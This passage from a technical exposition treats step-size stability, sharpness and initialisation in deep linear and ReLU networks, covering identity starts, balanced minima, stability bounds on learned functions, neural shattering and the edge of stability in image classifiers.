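These differences and the target determine the size of every weight at the end of training, and hence the sharpness. For three layers and the target 8, gradient flow from (1, 1, 1) ends at (2, 2, 2), where the sharpness is 48. From (4, 1, 0.25), which has the same product, it ends near (4.18, 1.56, 1.23), where the sharpness is about 72. Dividing these starting weights by ten makes the differences a hundred times smaller, and the final sharpness is again 48.0. Gradient flow therefore ends at or near a balanced minimum if the layers start out equal or if they all start out small.

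### The identity start

Suppose every weight in the chain starts at 1 and λ is positive. All the weights then receive the same update, so they stay equal at every step, whatever the step size. Their common value w follows

w → w − ηw^(L−1)(w^L − λ).

The only positive value at which w can settle is r = λ^(1/L). There all the weights are equal, so this is the balanced minimum, which tolerates the largest step size. To prove that w gets there, Nar and Sastry factor the update as

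w − r → μ(w)(w − r), with μ(w) = 1 − ηw^(L−1)(w^(L−1) + w^(L−2)r + … + r^(L−1)).

The multiplier μ(w) decreases as w grows. If 0 ≤ μ(w) < 1 at both w = 1 and w = r, the same holds everywhere in between. The iterates then approach r from one side, and each step reduces the distance to r by at least a fixed fraction. For λ ≥ 1, this condition on μ requires η ≤ 1/(Lλ^(2−2/L)). For λ < 1, η ≤ 1/L is sufficient.

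With three layers, the target 8 and η = 1/48, the weights go from 1 to 1.146, 1.324, 1.531, 1.746, 1.916, 1.990 and 2.000. This step size is half the stability limit of 0.042 because the proof does not allow overshooting. At η = 0.04, just below the limit, the weights overshoot 2 but still converge to it. From the unbalanced start (4, 4, 0.51), gradient descent diverges at η = 0.03.

Theorem 2 in Nar and Sastry's paper extends the result to matrices. The data are white, the target R is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and ρ is its largest singular value. If every layer starts as the identity matrix and

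η ≤ min{1/L, 1/(Lρ^(2−2/L))},

each layer converges to R^(1/L), the matrix with the same eigenvectors as R and the L-th roots of its eigenvalues. The identity matrix has the same form in every basis, so in the eigenvector basis of R all the layers start diagonal. Every update keeps them diagonal, and each eigenvalue of R becomes the target of a separate chain of single weights.

The theorem states a linear rate, meaning the distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. But the proof covers only positive eigenvalues, and the claim fails for a zero eigenvalue with two or more layers. The update is then w → w(1 − ηw^(2L−2)), and its multiplier approaches 1 as w shrinks. With three layers and η = 0.02, w is still about 0.19 after 10,000 steps.

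Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, independently proved a similar result for positive eigenvalues. Their proof requires a step size η ≤ 1/(L(1 + ρ²)) and enough layers to handle the spread of the eigenvalues. For deep networks and large ρ, this limit is close to Nar and Sastry's.

Nar and Sastry conclude that the identity start allows the largest step size. This is correct up to the factor of two when ρ is at least 1, but not for small targets. With three layers and the target 0.1, the balanced minimum is stable up to η ≈ 14.4, but gradient descent from (1, 1, 1) diverges at η = 3. It converges even at η = 10 when it starts from equal weights of 0.5, which are closer to the solution.

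### Negative eigenvalues

If λ is negative, the update from the identity start can be written as

w → w(1 − ηw^(L−2)(w^L − λ)).

If η is below 1/(1 − λ) and w is positive and at most 1, the factor in brackets lies between 0 and 1. The weights therefore shrink towards 0 without changing sign, so their product never becomes negative, and they converge to a saddle point.

Nar and Sastry's Theorem 3 covers symmetric targets R whose smallest eigenvalue λ_min is negative. If η satisfies the condition of Theorem 2 and is also at most 1/(1 − λ_min), the product converges to the positive semidefinite matrix (symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues) closest to R. Distance is measured in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The closest matrix has the same eigenvectors as R, with the negative eigenvalues replaced by zero. For the target diag(4, −1), gradient descent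 learns diag(4, 0), and the loss never falls below ½. The start that leads to the flattest minima for positive targets can therefore fail to fit a target with a negative eigenvalue, even though that target has minima that are stable at the same step size.

With an even number of layers, no step size helps, because an even power of w cannot be negative. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the loss then stays at or above ½λ² for any sequence of step sizes, even with a penalty that pulls the layers towards the identity. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) gives the same bound for any fixed step size, and its argument also needs an even depth. With an odd number of layers, a large step can jump over the saddle. For example, with three layers, a target of −1 and η = 0.6, the weights go from 1 to −0.2 and then converge to −1. Theorem 3 covers only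 step sizes up to 1/3 in this case.

If the exact identity start is changed by a small random amount, gradient descent eventually escapes the saddle, but the escape can be slow. Wu, Wang and Ma (2019), in *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks*, ran gradient descent on two weights with the target −1 from (0.999, 1.001), and the iterates spent a long time near (0, 0). The difference between the weights has to grow from 0.002 to about 2, and near the saddle it grows only by a factor of 1 + η per step. With a step size of η = 0.1, this thousandfold increase takes about 72 steps.

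Depth makes the delay much longer. In *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Shamir (2018) considered chains whose weights start close to 1 and whose target is negative. To reach the target, the product of the weights has to pass through zero, and by then all the weights have shrunk together. The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, which is now exponentially small in the depth, so the number of steps grows at least exponentially with depth.

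Matrices can avoid this because their product can change continuously from I to −I without passing near zero. Shamir tested 25 × 25 layers with the target −I at depths from two to eight, starting each layer at the identity plus random noise in every entry. The number of steps grew exponentially with depth when the noise had variance 1/(dL)², where d is the width and L is the depth, but not when it had the larger variance 1/(dL).

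Wu and colleagues avoid the saddle by setting the output layer to zero and all the other layers to the identity. They prove convergence at a linear rate for every square target matrix, at step sizes of order 1/L³. The differences between neighbouring layers again explain why. Under gradient flow, the layer before the output satisfies

W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ = I + W_LᵀW_L

throughout training, while the earlier layers stay balanced with each other. The product of all the layers before the output can therefore never shrink any direction below its original length, and the gradient of the output layer vanishes only when the error does.

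However, starting from unbalanced weights leads to a slightly sharper minimum. For two weights with the target −1, gradient flow from (1, 0) keeps an imbalance of 1 and ends at a sharpness of √5, about 2.24, while the flattest minimum has a sharpness of 2. With ten layers, the same calculation gives about 12.6 instead of 10.

In an earlier paper, Nar and Sastry propose a different remedy. They start two linear networks at the identity and subtract the output of one from that of the other. The subtracted network can then learn the target's negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In tests with 20 layers and random 20 × 20 targets whose eigenvalues lay between −1.5 and 1.5, the pair consistently converged faster than a single network.

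### How far this explains residual networks

A residual layer adds a learned change to its input. Without activations, it multiplies the input by I + N, where N holds the trainable weights. If every N starts at zero, the network starts as the identity. Adding layers to an ordinary network can raise even its training error, while residual networks have kept improving with depth. Nar and Sastry attribute this to stability. For an arbitrary step size, minima that divide the scaling equally among the layers are the most likely to be stable, and residual networks start training close to them.

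Hardt and Ma had earlier shown that while the layers of a linear network stay near the identity, its gradient is zero only at a global minimum. Gradient descent with a fixed step size could still oscillate. Nar and Sastry's Theorem 2 rules out this oscillation, but only for white data and targets without negative eigenvalues.

In a linear network, the argument is about the starting weights, not the architecture. The gradient with respect to N equals the gradient with respect to I + N, so an ordinary linear network that starts at the identity goes through the same sequence of products as a network with layers I + N that starts at N = 0. With nonlinear activations, the two networks are no longer equivalent, and the linear model cannot be used to isolate what the direct connection from a layer's input to its output contributes.

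The identity start's advantage over ordinary random starts also depends on the target. For single weights and a negative target, Shamir proved that training takes exponential time both from starts near 1 and from a common random start with mean zero and variance 1. Nar and Sastry suggest that length-preserving matrices, such as rotations, might work about as well as the identity. For single weights, this means starting each one at 1 or −1. Shamir notes that gradient descent with small steps can then fail if the product of the weights starts with the wrong sign.

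The linear model therefore supports the claim that starting with equally scaled layers widens the range of usable step sizes, but it does not establish that this is the main reason residual networks train well.

### Small and large random starts

Marion and Chizat also measured the final sharpness in the experiments where they found that the cut-off step size hardly depends on the scale of a random start. Their networks had ten layers of width five and a single output. They drew every weight from a normal distribution with mean zero, varied its standard deviation, and repeated each setting at least 20 times. Their loss omits the factor ½, so the least possible sharpness is about 20 for ten layers and a target of length 1.

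| Step size η | Threshold 2/η | Threshold divided by least sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 400 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.07 | 28.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 |

When the starting weights were small, gradient descent ended near the lowest sharpness of any minimum, at every step size that allowed training. With larger starting weights, the final sharpness rose until it levelled off at 2/η. The scale of the starting weights therefore matters most when the step size is small. At η = 0.005 the final sharpness can vary by a factor of 20, while at η = 0.07 it can vary only a little, because the sharpness of the flattest minima is already close to 2/η.

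The differences between the layers explain this pattern. With random starting weights, these differences grow with the square of the weights' standard deviation, so large starting weights are far from balanced, and gradient flow from them leads to sharp minima. If such a minimum is unstable at the chosen step size, oscillation brings the sharpness down to about 2/η. In single runs with a standard deviation of 0.35, the network reached this edge of stability at η = 0.1 but not at η = 0.02. Kim and Lee likewise state that large steps noticeably improve the balance between layers only if the starting weights are strongly unbalanced.

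The sharpness at the start depends even more strongly on scale. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) calculates the expected sharpness of random linear networks, measured as the sum of the curvature in all directions. For L layers of equal width d and weights with standard deviation σ, this sum is proportional to L(dσ²)^(L−1). With ten layers, doubling σ multiplies it by 4⁹, or about 260,000. The largest eigenvalue need not grow by exactly this factor, but the formula helps explain why it can start far above 2/η when the initial weights are moderately larger.

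In these experiments all the global minima compute the same function, so the starting weights affect the sharpness of the minimum reached but not its predictions. Marion and Chizat also trained five-layer networks on 15 examples with 20 input components, where many different functions fit the data. Runs that ended at sharper minima tended to predict worse on new data. On average, the gap between test and training error was about 2.6 times as large when the sharpness was ten times as large. This is a correlation across random starts and doesn't establish that sharpness causes the larger gap.

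### Why small starts align the layers

Marion and Chizat proved that gradient flow from small starting weights ends at a minimum whose sharpness is close to the lowest of any minimum. Gradient flow conserves the matrices W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} − W_kW_kᵀ. If the starting weights are tiny, these matrices are almost zero, so W_kW_kᵀ stays close to W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} throughout training.

The last layer has one output, so W_L is a single row and W_LᵀW_L has rank one, with only one nonzero singular value. Since W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ is nearly the same matrix, W_{L−1} also has only one large singular value, about equal to that of W_L. The direction of its strongest output must match the input direction that W_L amplifies. The same reasoning applies to W_{L−2} and so on down to the first layer. So training produces nearly rank-one layers that pass a single signal from one to the next, each amplifying it by about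 the same factor.

The theorem bounds the deviation from this picture using a number ε that grows with the squares of the starting weights. In each layer, the squares of all the singular values except the largest add up to at most ε, and the squared largest singular values of any two layers differ by at most ε. By the end of training, the largest singular value of every layer lies between (‖w*‖/2)^(1/L) and (2‖w*‖)^(1/L), where w* is the target vector. For ten layers and a target of length 1, this range is 0.93 to 1.07.

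The final sharpness is then at most 4κ times the least possible value, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest mean square of the inputs along any direction. This factor does not depend on width or depth. For white data it is 4, so the minimum that gradient flow reaches is stable at any step size below a quarter of the cut-off.

The proof requires much smaller starting weights than the experiments use. One of its conditions is 32L√ε ≤ 1, so with ten layers ε can be at most about 10⁻⁵. For layers of width five, the standard deviation of the starting weights would have to be below about 0.0004. The theorem also assumes that the initial loss is no higher than the loss with all weights at zero, which holds, for example, if one layer starts at zero.

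Such small starts lead to flatter minima, but training is slow because it begins near the saddle at zero. If all the weights in a chain with the target 1 start at α, gradient flow leaves the saddle after a time of roughly α^(2−L)/(L − 2). With ten layers and η = 0.1, this is about 300 steps for α = 0.5 and 82,000 for α = 0.25. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, notes that training is faster from starts away from the origin and learns all the singular values of the target at the same time.

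The rank-one structure depends on the network having a single output. Jacot and colleagues found in 2021 that with several outputs, gradient descent from very small starting weights moves from saddle to saddle, and the rank of the layers increases after each one.

Evidence from nonlinear networks is mixed. Marion and Chizat found the same dependence on scale and step size in networks with GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. But when they added noise to the training labels, the sharpness reached 2/η at every scale and step size they tested, probably because the networks fitted the noise. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports slightly stronger alignment between layers when the starting weights are smaller. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, however, the layers were most balanced at a step size of 0.01 and less balanced at smaller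 and larger ones.

### Random residual starts

Marion and Chizat also studied layers that start at the identity plus random noise,

W_k = I + (s/√(Ld))N_k,

where the entries of N_k are independent standard normal numbers and s sets the noise level. The factor 1/√(Ld) keeps the product of the layers from exploding or vanishing as the depth grows. A fixed vector p turns the output of the last layer into a single number.

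Gradient flow provably converges to a global minimum with high probability if the network is wide and deep enough and the initial loss is close enough to the minimum loss. During training, each layer moves by a distance of order 1/L, so the layers stay similar in scale. The final sharpness is at most Cκ times the least possible value, where C depends only on the noise level s.

This bound is much weaker than the one for small starting weights. In the proof, C is larger than 4,000, so the theorem limits how fast the sharpness can grow with depth but does not show that the sharpness is near its minimum. The theorem also requires the initial loss to be very close to its minimum, within about 10⁻¹¹ for white data and a vector p of length 1.

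The experiments with residual starts were far less restrictive. Gradient descent again ended near the lowest sharpness when the starting weights had little noise and near 2/η when they had a lot. The initial sharpness varied less with the noise level than with the scale of fully random weights.

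## ReLU networks, where stability restricts the learned function

In the deep linear networks considered above, the step size mainly affects how one function is split across the layers. In a network with nonlinear activations, two minima with zero training loss agree on the training inputs but can differ everywhere else. The step size rules out sharp minima, so it can change the network's predictions on inputs outside the training set.

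Most of the theory concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The ReLU function σ(z) = max(0, z) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With a single input x and k hidden units, the network computes

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + v_kσ(w_kx + b_k) + c.

Each unit is zero on one side of its knot, the point x = −bᵢ/wᵢ, and a sloping line on the other. The function f therefore consists of straight pieces, and each unit changes the slope by |vᵢwᵢ| at its knot. If there are at least as many units as training examples, infinitely many such functions pass through all the examples. Weights that make f pass through all the examples are called interpolating solutions.

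Suppose the training inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and all the labels are zero. The function f = 0 fits them exactly. So does a function that is zero except for a tall spike between 0 and 1, where there are no training inputs.

The Hessian connects such functions to the step size. If the loss is half the mean squared error over n examples, the Hessian at an interpolating solution is

H = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇f(xⱼ)∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ,

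where ∇f(xⱼ) contains the derivatives of the output at xⱼ with respect to all the weights. The sharpness is high when small changes in the weights can change the outputs a lot.

### A limit on the outputs

Nar and Sastry gave an early bound for ReLU networks in 2018. In their version the biases are fixed, there is no output bias c, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors instead of half the mean. If gradient descent converges from a random start, then almost surely

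‖xⱼ‖ · ‖f(xⱼ)‖ ≤ 1/η

for every training input xⱼ.

For a network with one output, the reason is short. Let h be the vector of hidden-unit outputs at xⱼ, and v the vector of output weights of the active units. The squared length of ∇f(xⱼ) is

‖h‖² + ‖v‖²‖xⱼ‖² ≥ 2‖h‖‖v‖‖xⱼ‖ ≥ 2|f(xⱼ)|‖xⱼ‖.

With the summed loss, the sharpness is at least this large for each example, and at a stable minimum it is at most 2/η.

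At an interpolating solution, f(xⱼ) equals the label, so the bound is the same for every function that fits the data exactly. It therefore limits the step size for the whole data set. For example, if an input has length 10 and label 5, gradient descent cannot converge to an exact fit with η above 0.02.

Nar and Sastry fitted a piecewise continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 with 20 hidden units and 1,000 evenly spaced inputs. At η = 0.0002, gradient descent converged to a function close to the target. At η = 0.0003, the network ended up alternating between two functions from one step to the next. These step sizes are small because the loss is a sum over the inputs. They correspond to 0.4 and 0.6 when the loss is half the mean squared error.

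The experiment shows how sensitive training is to the step size, but it hardly tests the bound. At these settings, the bound excludes only functions with values in the thousands. The bound is this loose because it counts only one example's contribution to the sharpness, while all 1,000 contribute.

Nar and Sastry (2019), in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, bounded how steep the whole learned function can be when the biases are also trained. If the biases end at zero, the distance between two outputs is at most 2m/(ηλ) times the distance between their inputs, where m is the largest number of units that any input can activate. Each unit has a matrix, the sum of xxᵀ over the training inputs that activate it, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of any of these matrices. The bound does not depend on the labels. But if the training inputs that activate some unit do not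 span the input space, λ is zero and there is no bound.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, also showed that flat minima limit the gradient of the learned function with respect to its input. Their argument relies on the first layer multiplying its weights by the inputs, so that changing an input has a similar effect to changing those weights. Nacson and colleagues later wrote that this bound extends to deep networks but depends on the size of the first layer's weights, which can be large.

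### From sharpness to changes of slope

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) gives a sharper result for networks with one input, a bound on a weighted sum of all the changes of slope in the learned function.

The bound follows from averaging the vectors ∇f(xⱼ) over the training inputs. Let q be the unit vector in the direction of this average. Then qᵀHq is the mean of (q·∇f(xⱼ))², which is at least the square of the mean of q·∇f(xⱼ). The latter mean is the length of the average gradient, so the sharpness is at least that length squared.

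Now consider one hidden unit with input weight w, output weight v and its knot at t. Let P be the fraction of training inputs that activate it, and M the mean of those inputs. The entries of the average gradient for this unit are P|w||M − t| for the output weight, vPM for the input weight and vP for the bias. Their squares add up to

P²w²(M − t)² + P²v²(1 + M²) ≥ 2|vw| · P²|M − t|√(1 + M²).

The right side contains only the product |vw|, which is the change of slope at the knot. A unit can be active to the left or to the right of its knot, so let g(t) be the smaller of the two values of P²|M − t|√(1 + M²). The output bias c adds 1 to the squared length. Adding up all the units gives

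sharpness ≥ 1 + 2 Σ g(t) · |change of slope at t|,

where the sum runs over the knots. Since the sharpness of a stable minimum is at most 2/η,

Σ g(t) · |change of slope at t| ≤ 1/η − ½.

Mulayoff and colleagues write the left side as ∫|f″(x)|g(x)dx, with f″ concentrated at the knots. It is a weighted total variation of the slope.

The weight g is largest near the middle of the training inputs, falls towards the edges and is zero outside their range. We can see how much this matters by placing the base of a spike in different gaps between the five training inputs from the example above. The spike has height 2, and its sides have slopes of 8 and −8.

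| Function with zero training loss | Weighted change of slope | Unstable for η above |
|---|---|---|
| f = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Spike from 1.25 to 1.75 | 1.43 | 0.52 |
| Spike from 0.25 to 0.75 | 9.23 | 0.10 |

At η = 0.2, gradient descent can't settle at a network with the spike near the middle, but the bound allows the same spike near the edge. Beyond the last training input, the bound allows spikes of any height.

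Mulayoff and colleagues tested the effect by running gradient descent twice from the same starting weights. In the second run, they tripled the step size when the weights were close to a minimum. The loss jumped, and training then converged to a different minimum, where the learned function was smoother. Its changes in slope became smaller mainly where g is large.

The theorem assumes that no knot lies on a training input, because the loss is not twice differentiable when one does. This assumption is restrictive at large step sizes, since the smoothest functions that fit the data tend to have knots at the training inputs. A second theorem covers such cases with an extra error term, which is small if the weights are bounded and the network has few unneeded units relative to the number of examples.

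The stability bound holds for any starting weights, unlike results for very wide networks. According to *Implicit Bias in Wide Neural Networks* (Montúfar, 2021), gradient descent on very wide networks in regression with one input finds functions that keep the squared second derivative small, measured relative to the initial function. The distribution of the starting weights determines how much curvature counts at each point. Squaring favours many small bends over one large one. The stability bound instead adds up absolute changes of slope, so one bend of size 1 counts as much as ten nearby bends of size 0.1, and functions with few knots are not at a disadvantage.

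### Noisy labels

Labels usually contain errors, and a network that fits the labels exactly also fits the errors. In *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that large gradient descent steps prevent such an exact fit in ReLU networks with one input.

Their example has n evenly spaced inputs, a true function that is zero everywhere, and labels with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart, while their labels typically differ by about σ. A function that fits every label exactly therefore needs slopes of order σn, and its slope must change by a similar amount at around n places. With high probability, the weighted sum of these changes is at least of order σn². The stability bound then allows an exact fit only if the step size η is of order 1/n² or smaller, however many hidden units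 the network has.

At larger step sizes, any stable minimum has some training error, and the bound needs a correction. The Hessian then contains a second term, in which each error multiplies the second derivatives of the output. If all inputs lie within a distance R ≥ 1 of zero, this term can lower the sharpness by at most 2R√(2L), where L is the training loss. Qiao and colleagues thus obtain

∫|f″(x)|g(x)dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + R√(2L).

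This limits how closely the network can follow the noise. In the interior of the data range, the average squared difference between the learned and the true function shrinks like n^(−4/5), apart from logarithmic factors. No method has a faster rate for all functions with a bounded total change of slope. Methods whose predictions are linear in the labels, including networks that behave like linear models in their weights, cannot do better than n^(−2/3). With ten times as many examples, the first rate reduces the error by a factor of 6.3 and the second by 4.6.

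The n^(−4/5) rate depends on several assumptions:

- The error is measured only on an interval where g stays above a fixed positive value. For uniformly distributed inputs, this can be the middle two thirds of the range.
- The true function's total change of slope is small enough for the chosen step size.
- The weights stay bounded, and the loss is twice differentiable at the minimum.
- The network fits the noisy labels in the interval at least as well as the true function does.

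Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches a minimum with the last property, but it did so in their experiments for a wide range of step sizes. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on 30 inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The target was the tent function 1 − 2|x|, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. At a step size of η = 0.4, the learned function had few bends. As they reduced the step size to 0.01, the learned functions had more bends and began to follow the noise.

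The error was lowest at an intermediate step size, because very large steps force the function to be too simple. At the large step sizes, most of the knots had moved outside the range of the inputs. The target is well within the limit at η = 0.4. Its slope changes once, by 4, at the centre, where g is about 0.067, and the bound for an exact fit would allow this change up to η ≈ 1.3.

The guarantee is weaker when it includes the edges of the data range. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) guarantee a rate of n^(−4/11) over the full range of a single uniformly distributed input. They also prove that no method can achieve a rate faster than n^(−1/2) for all functions whose weighted change of slope is bounded. Both rates are slower than n^(−4/5) because g is close to zero near the edges, so the function can bend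 sharply there.

### Several inputs and the scale of the starting weights

With several inputs, each unit bends the function along a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional plane. Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extended the bound to this case:

Σᵢ |vᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ gᵢ ≤ 1/η − ½.

The weight gᵢ has the same form as before, except that the average distance of the active inputs from the unit's boundary replaces |M − t|. gᵢ is large if the boundary cuts through the middle of the data, and very small if it separates a few inputs from the rest.

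The first experiment trained a ReLU network with 40 hidden units on 100 sampled examples, each with 20 inputs, until the loss was below 10⁻⁸. The sharpness at the end of training matched 2/η at every step size η. The learned functions became smoother as η increased, and the biases grew, which moved the bends away from the centre of the data.

The second experiment used a network with 200 hidden units, trained with mini-batches on 512 MNIST images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1. Larger steps again led to flatter minima and smoother functions, and accuracy on 4,000 other images improved. About 30 training images lay exactly on the boundary of some unit, which violates an assumption of the theorem, but the sharpness stayed at or below 2/η.

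Nacson and colleagues began both experiments with weights about ten times their usual starting size so that the effect would appear over a wide range of step sizes, from 0.0001 to 0.1. They then repeated the MNIST runs with starting weights of 1, 5, 10 and 15 times the usual size.

With the two largest initialization scales, the sharpness followed 2/η at every step size. With the two smaller scales, it stayed constant at small step sizes and fell only once 2/η had dropped to that constant value, much as Marion and Chizat found in deep linear networks. With starting weights of the usual size, the sharpness began to fall at a step size well below the common 0.1, so the effect does not depend on unusually large starting weights. However, the improvement in accuracy comes from the runs with large starting weights.

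Practitioners often lower the step size towards the end of training, which formally loosens the bound. But Nacson and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Gilmer and colleagues in which the larger initial step size often still controlled the final sharpness.

The bound also limits which functions a network with one hidden layer can learn. Without a restriction on the weights, such networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Nacson and colleagues proved that this is no longer true for stable minima. Their counterexample with two inputs is the pyramid

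max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|).

The edges of the pyramid are short segments, but each hidden unit bends the function along an entire line. Approximating the pyramid more closely requires units whose weighted sum grows without limit, so at any fixed step size the better approximations are unstable. A small network with a second hidden layer can represent the pyramid exactly, and gradient descent converged to it in their test. They also proved that, for an odd number of inputs, networks with one hidden layer can stably approximate any sufficiently smooth function if the step size is small enough for that function.

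### The rescaling objection

Multiplying a ReLU unit's input weight and bias by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but can change the sharpness greatly, as in the two-weight product. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this in 2017 to show that sharp minima can generalise (predict well on new data). Any ReLU network that predicts well can be rescaled to have arbitrarily high sharpness without changing its predictions, so high sharpness alone cannot explain poor predictions.

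The function-space bounds avoid this problem because they hold for every copy. Rescaling a network can raise its sharpness without limit but cannot lower it below 1 plus twice the weighted change of slope. A network with low sharpness must therefore compute a function whose weighted change of slope is small, but a network with high sharpness may compute a smooth or a rough function.

The measurements by Nacson and colleagues illustrate both parts of this argument. In the run with 20 inputs, the network at the end of training was far sharper than its flattest copy, which computes the same function. The sharpness of the flattest copy was close to the lower bound, so it reflects how much the function bends.

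This answers the objection for claims about which functions are stable, but showing that stable functions predict well takes a second step. Qiao and colleagues proved that step for networks with one input variable, away from the edges of the data. The guarantee is much weaker with more input variables.

### Neural shattering

A network with two inputs can fit noise at a very flat minimum. Place n training inputs on a circle of radius 1 and give them any labels. A straight line can separate each input from all the others, so one hidden unit per example is enough. Each unit is active on its own example, where it produces the correct label, and is zero on the rest. If each unit's input and output weights are suitably scaled, the sharpness is at most

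1 + 2√2 · Y/n,

where Y is the largest label in absolute value. For 100 examples with labels up to 3, this is about 1.08, so the minimum is stable at step sizes up to about 1.84. The network has learned nothing, because it outputs zero on almost the whole disc inside the circle.

With one-dimensional inputs, a single ReLU unit can isolate an example only at the two ends of the data range. A unit is active on everything to one side of its knot, so a unit that is active on an example in the middle is also active on many others. In higher dimensions, more examples lie on the outside of the data, where a single unit can isolate them. The unit's weights have to be large because its output must rise from zero to the label over a very short distance. If the 100 examples on the circle are evenly spaced, a label of 3 requires a slope of more than 1,500. But the unit adds little to the sharpness because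 it is active on only one example in a hundred.

Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, because the units divide the data into small pieces. They analyse inputs distributed uniformly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. For a unit whose boundary is at distance t from the centre, the weight g shrinks like (1 − t)^(d+2) as t approaches 1. At t = 0.9, this expression is 0.001 when d = 1 and 10⁻¹² when d = 10. The share of the ball within 0.1 of its surface grows from 10% to 65% between the same two cases, so the bound becomes weakest where most of the data are. The number of separate directions in which units can isolate examples also grows exponentially with d.

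Stable minima still generalise in this setting, meaning that the difference between training error and expected error on new data tends to zero as n grows. But the guaranteed rate is only n^(−1/(2d+2)), and Liang and colleagues proved that the worst case is no better than n^(−2/(d+1)). At the second rate, halving the error takes 32 times as many examples with nine inputs and 1,024 times as many with 19. For networks trained with a penalty on the size of the weights, the guaranteed rate is about n^(−1/4) for any number of inputs. The penalty rules out shattering because it applies to large weights even if the unit is rarely active.

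These lower bounds concern the worst functions that stability allows, and gradient descent did reach such functions in the experiments. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs. At η = 0.9, the sharpness oscillated around 2/η, each unit was active on at most about 10% of the examples, and the weights stayed large. The mean squared error relative to the true function was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1, so the network had largely memorised the noise. With η = 0.01 and a penalty on the weights, all units stayed active and the error was about 0.055. The second run changed both the step size and the penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

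Other runs varied one factor at a time. At η = 0.5 without a penalty, increasing the number of inputs from one to six lowered the training loss but raised the error relative to the true function. With five inputs, raising the step size increased the share of units that were active on only a small part of the data, and the weights of the remaining active units grew. In one set of runs with five inputs, large steps gave worse predictions than small ones. The first experiment by Nacson and colleagues is consistent with these results. Gradient descent fitted all 100 labels, even though they were random numbers unrelated to the 20 inputs.

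On the MNIST digits, by contrast, larger steps improved accuracy. The two results are compatible because the weight g depends on how the inputs are distributed, and images of digits are not spread uniformly through a ball. Liang and colleagues leave other distributions and deeper networks to future work.

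## Image classifiers trained on the full data set

For deep networks with nonlinear activations, most of the evidence about stability comes from experiments. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) began this line of experiments in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained image classifiers with gradient descent and measured the sharpness during training. The sharpness usually rose to the threshold 2/η and stayed there while the loss kept falling.

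Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network has one output per class, and the loss is the squared difference between the outputs and a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Every update used the gradient over all 5,000 images, which is called full-batch training.

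### Sharpness rises to the threshold

The smallest step size was η = 2/600, which gives a threshold of 600. The sharpness dipped briefly at the start, then rose until the network classified 99% of the training images correctly, but stayed below 600 throughout. Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening.

At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and the oscillation grew, as expected from the linear approximation. For about 200 steps it was too small to affect the loss noticeably, and then the loss jumped. On a quadratic loss the iterates would have diverged, but here the loss came back down and kept falling over the long run, with many short rises. During this phase, called the edge of stability, the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

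In another run, Cohen and colleagues tested whether the step size was limiting the sharpness. They trained with η = 2/200 until the sharpness settled near 200, then cut the step size to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

Sharpness can rise much more in standard networks. When a VGG network (a common convolutional image classifier) was trained on all of CIFAR-10 with a numerical approximation of gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a step size below about 0.0009 to stay stable along this whole path, and training would then take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, gradient descent finished in 329 steps, although the stability threshold at that step size is a sharpness of only 12.5.

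For many of the networks, gradient descent stayed close to the path of gradient flow until the sharpness on that path reached 2/η. For these networks, if the sharpness starts at λ₀ and peaks at λ_max along the flow, step sizes between 2/λ_max and 2/λ₀ lead to the edge of stability. This range is roughly 0.0009 to 0.32 for the VGG network. A deep linear network and a Transformer, a type of network common in language models, also reached the edge of stability but did not follow the flow as closely. If the sharpness starts above 2/η, a catapult can first bring it down. According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), progressive sharpening then returns it to 2/η.

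Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven combinations of architecture and activation. Progressive sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. The effect of width is consistent with the lazy phase described earlier, in which the curvature of a wide network hardly changes.

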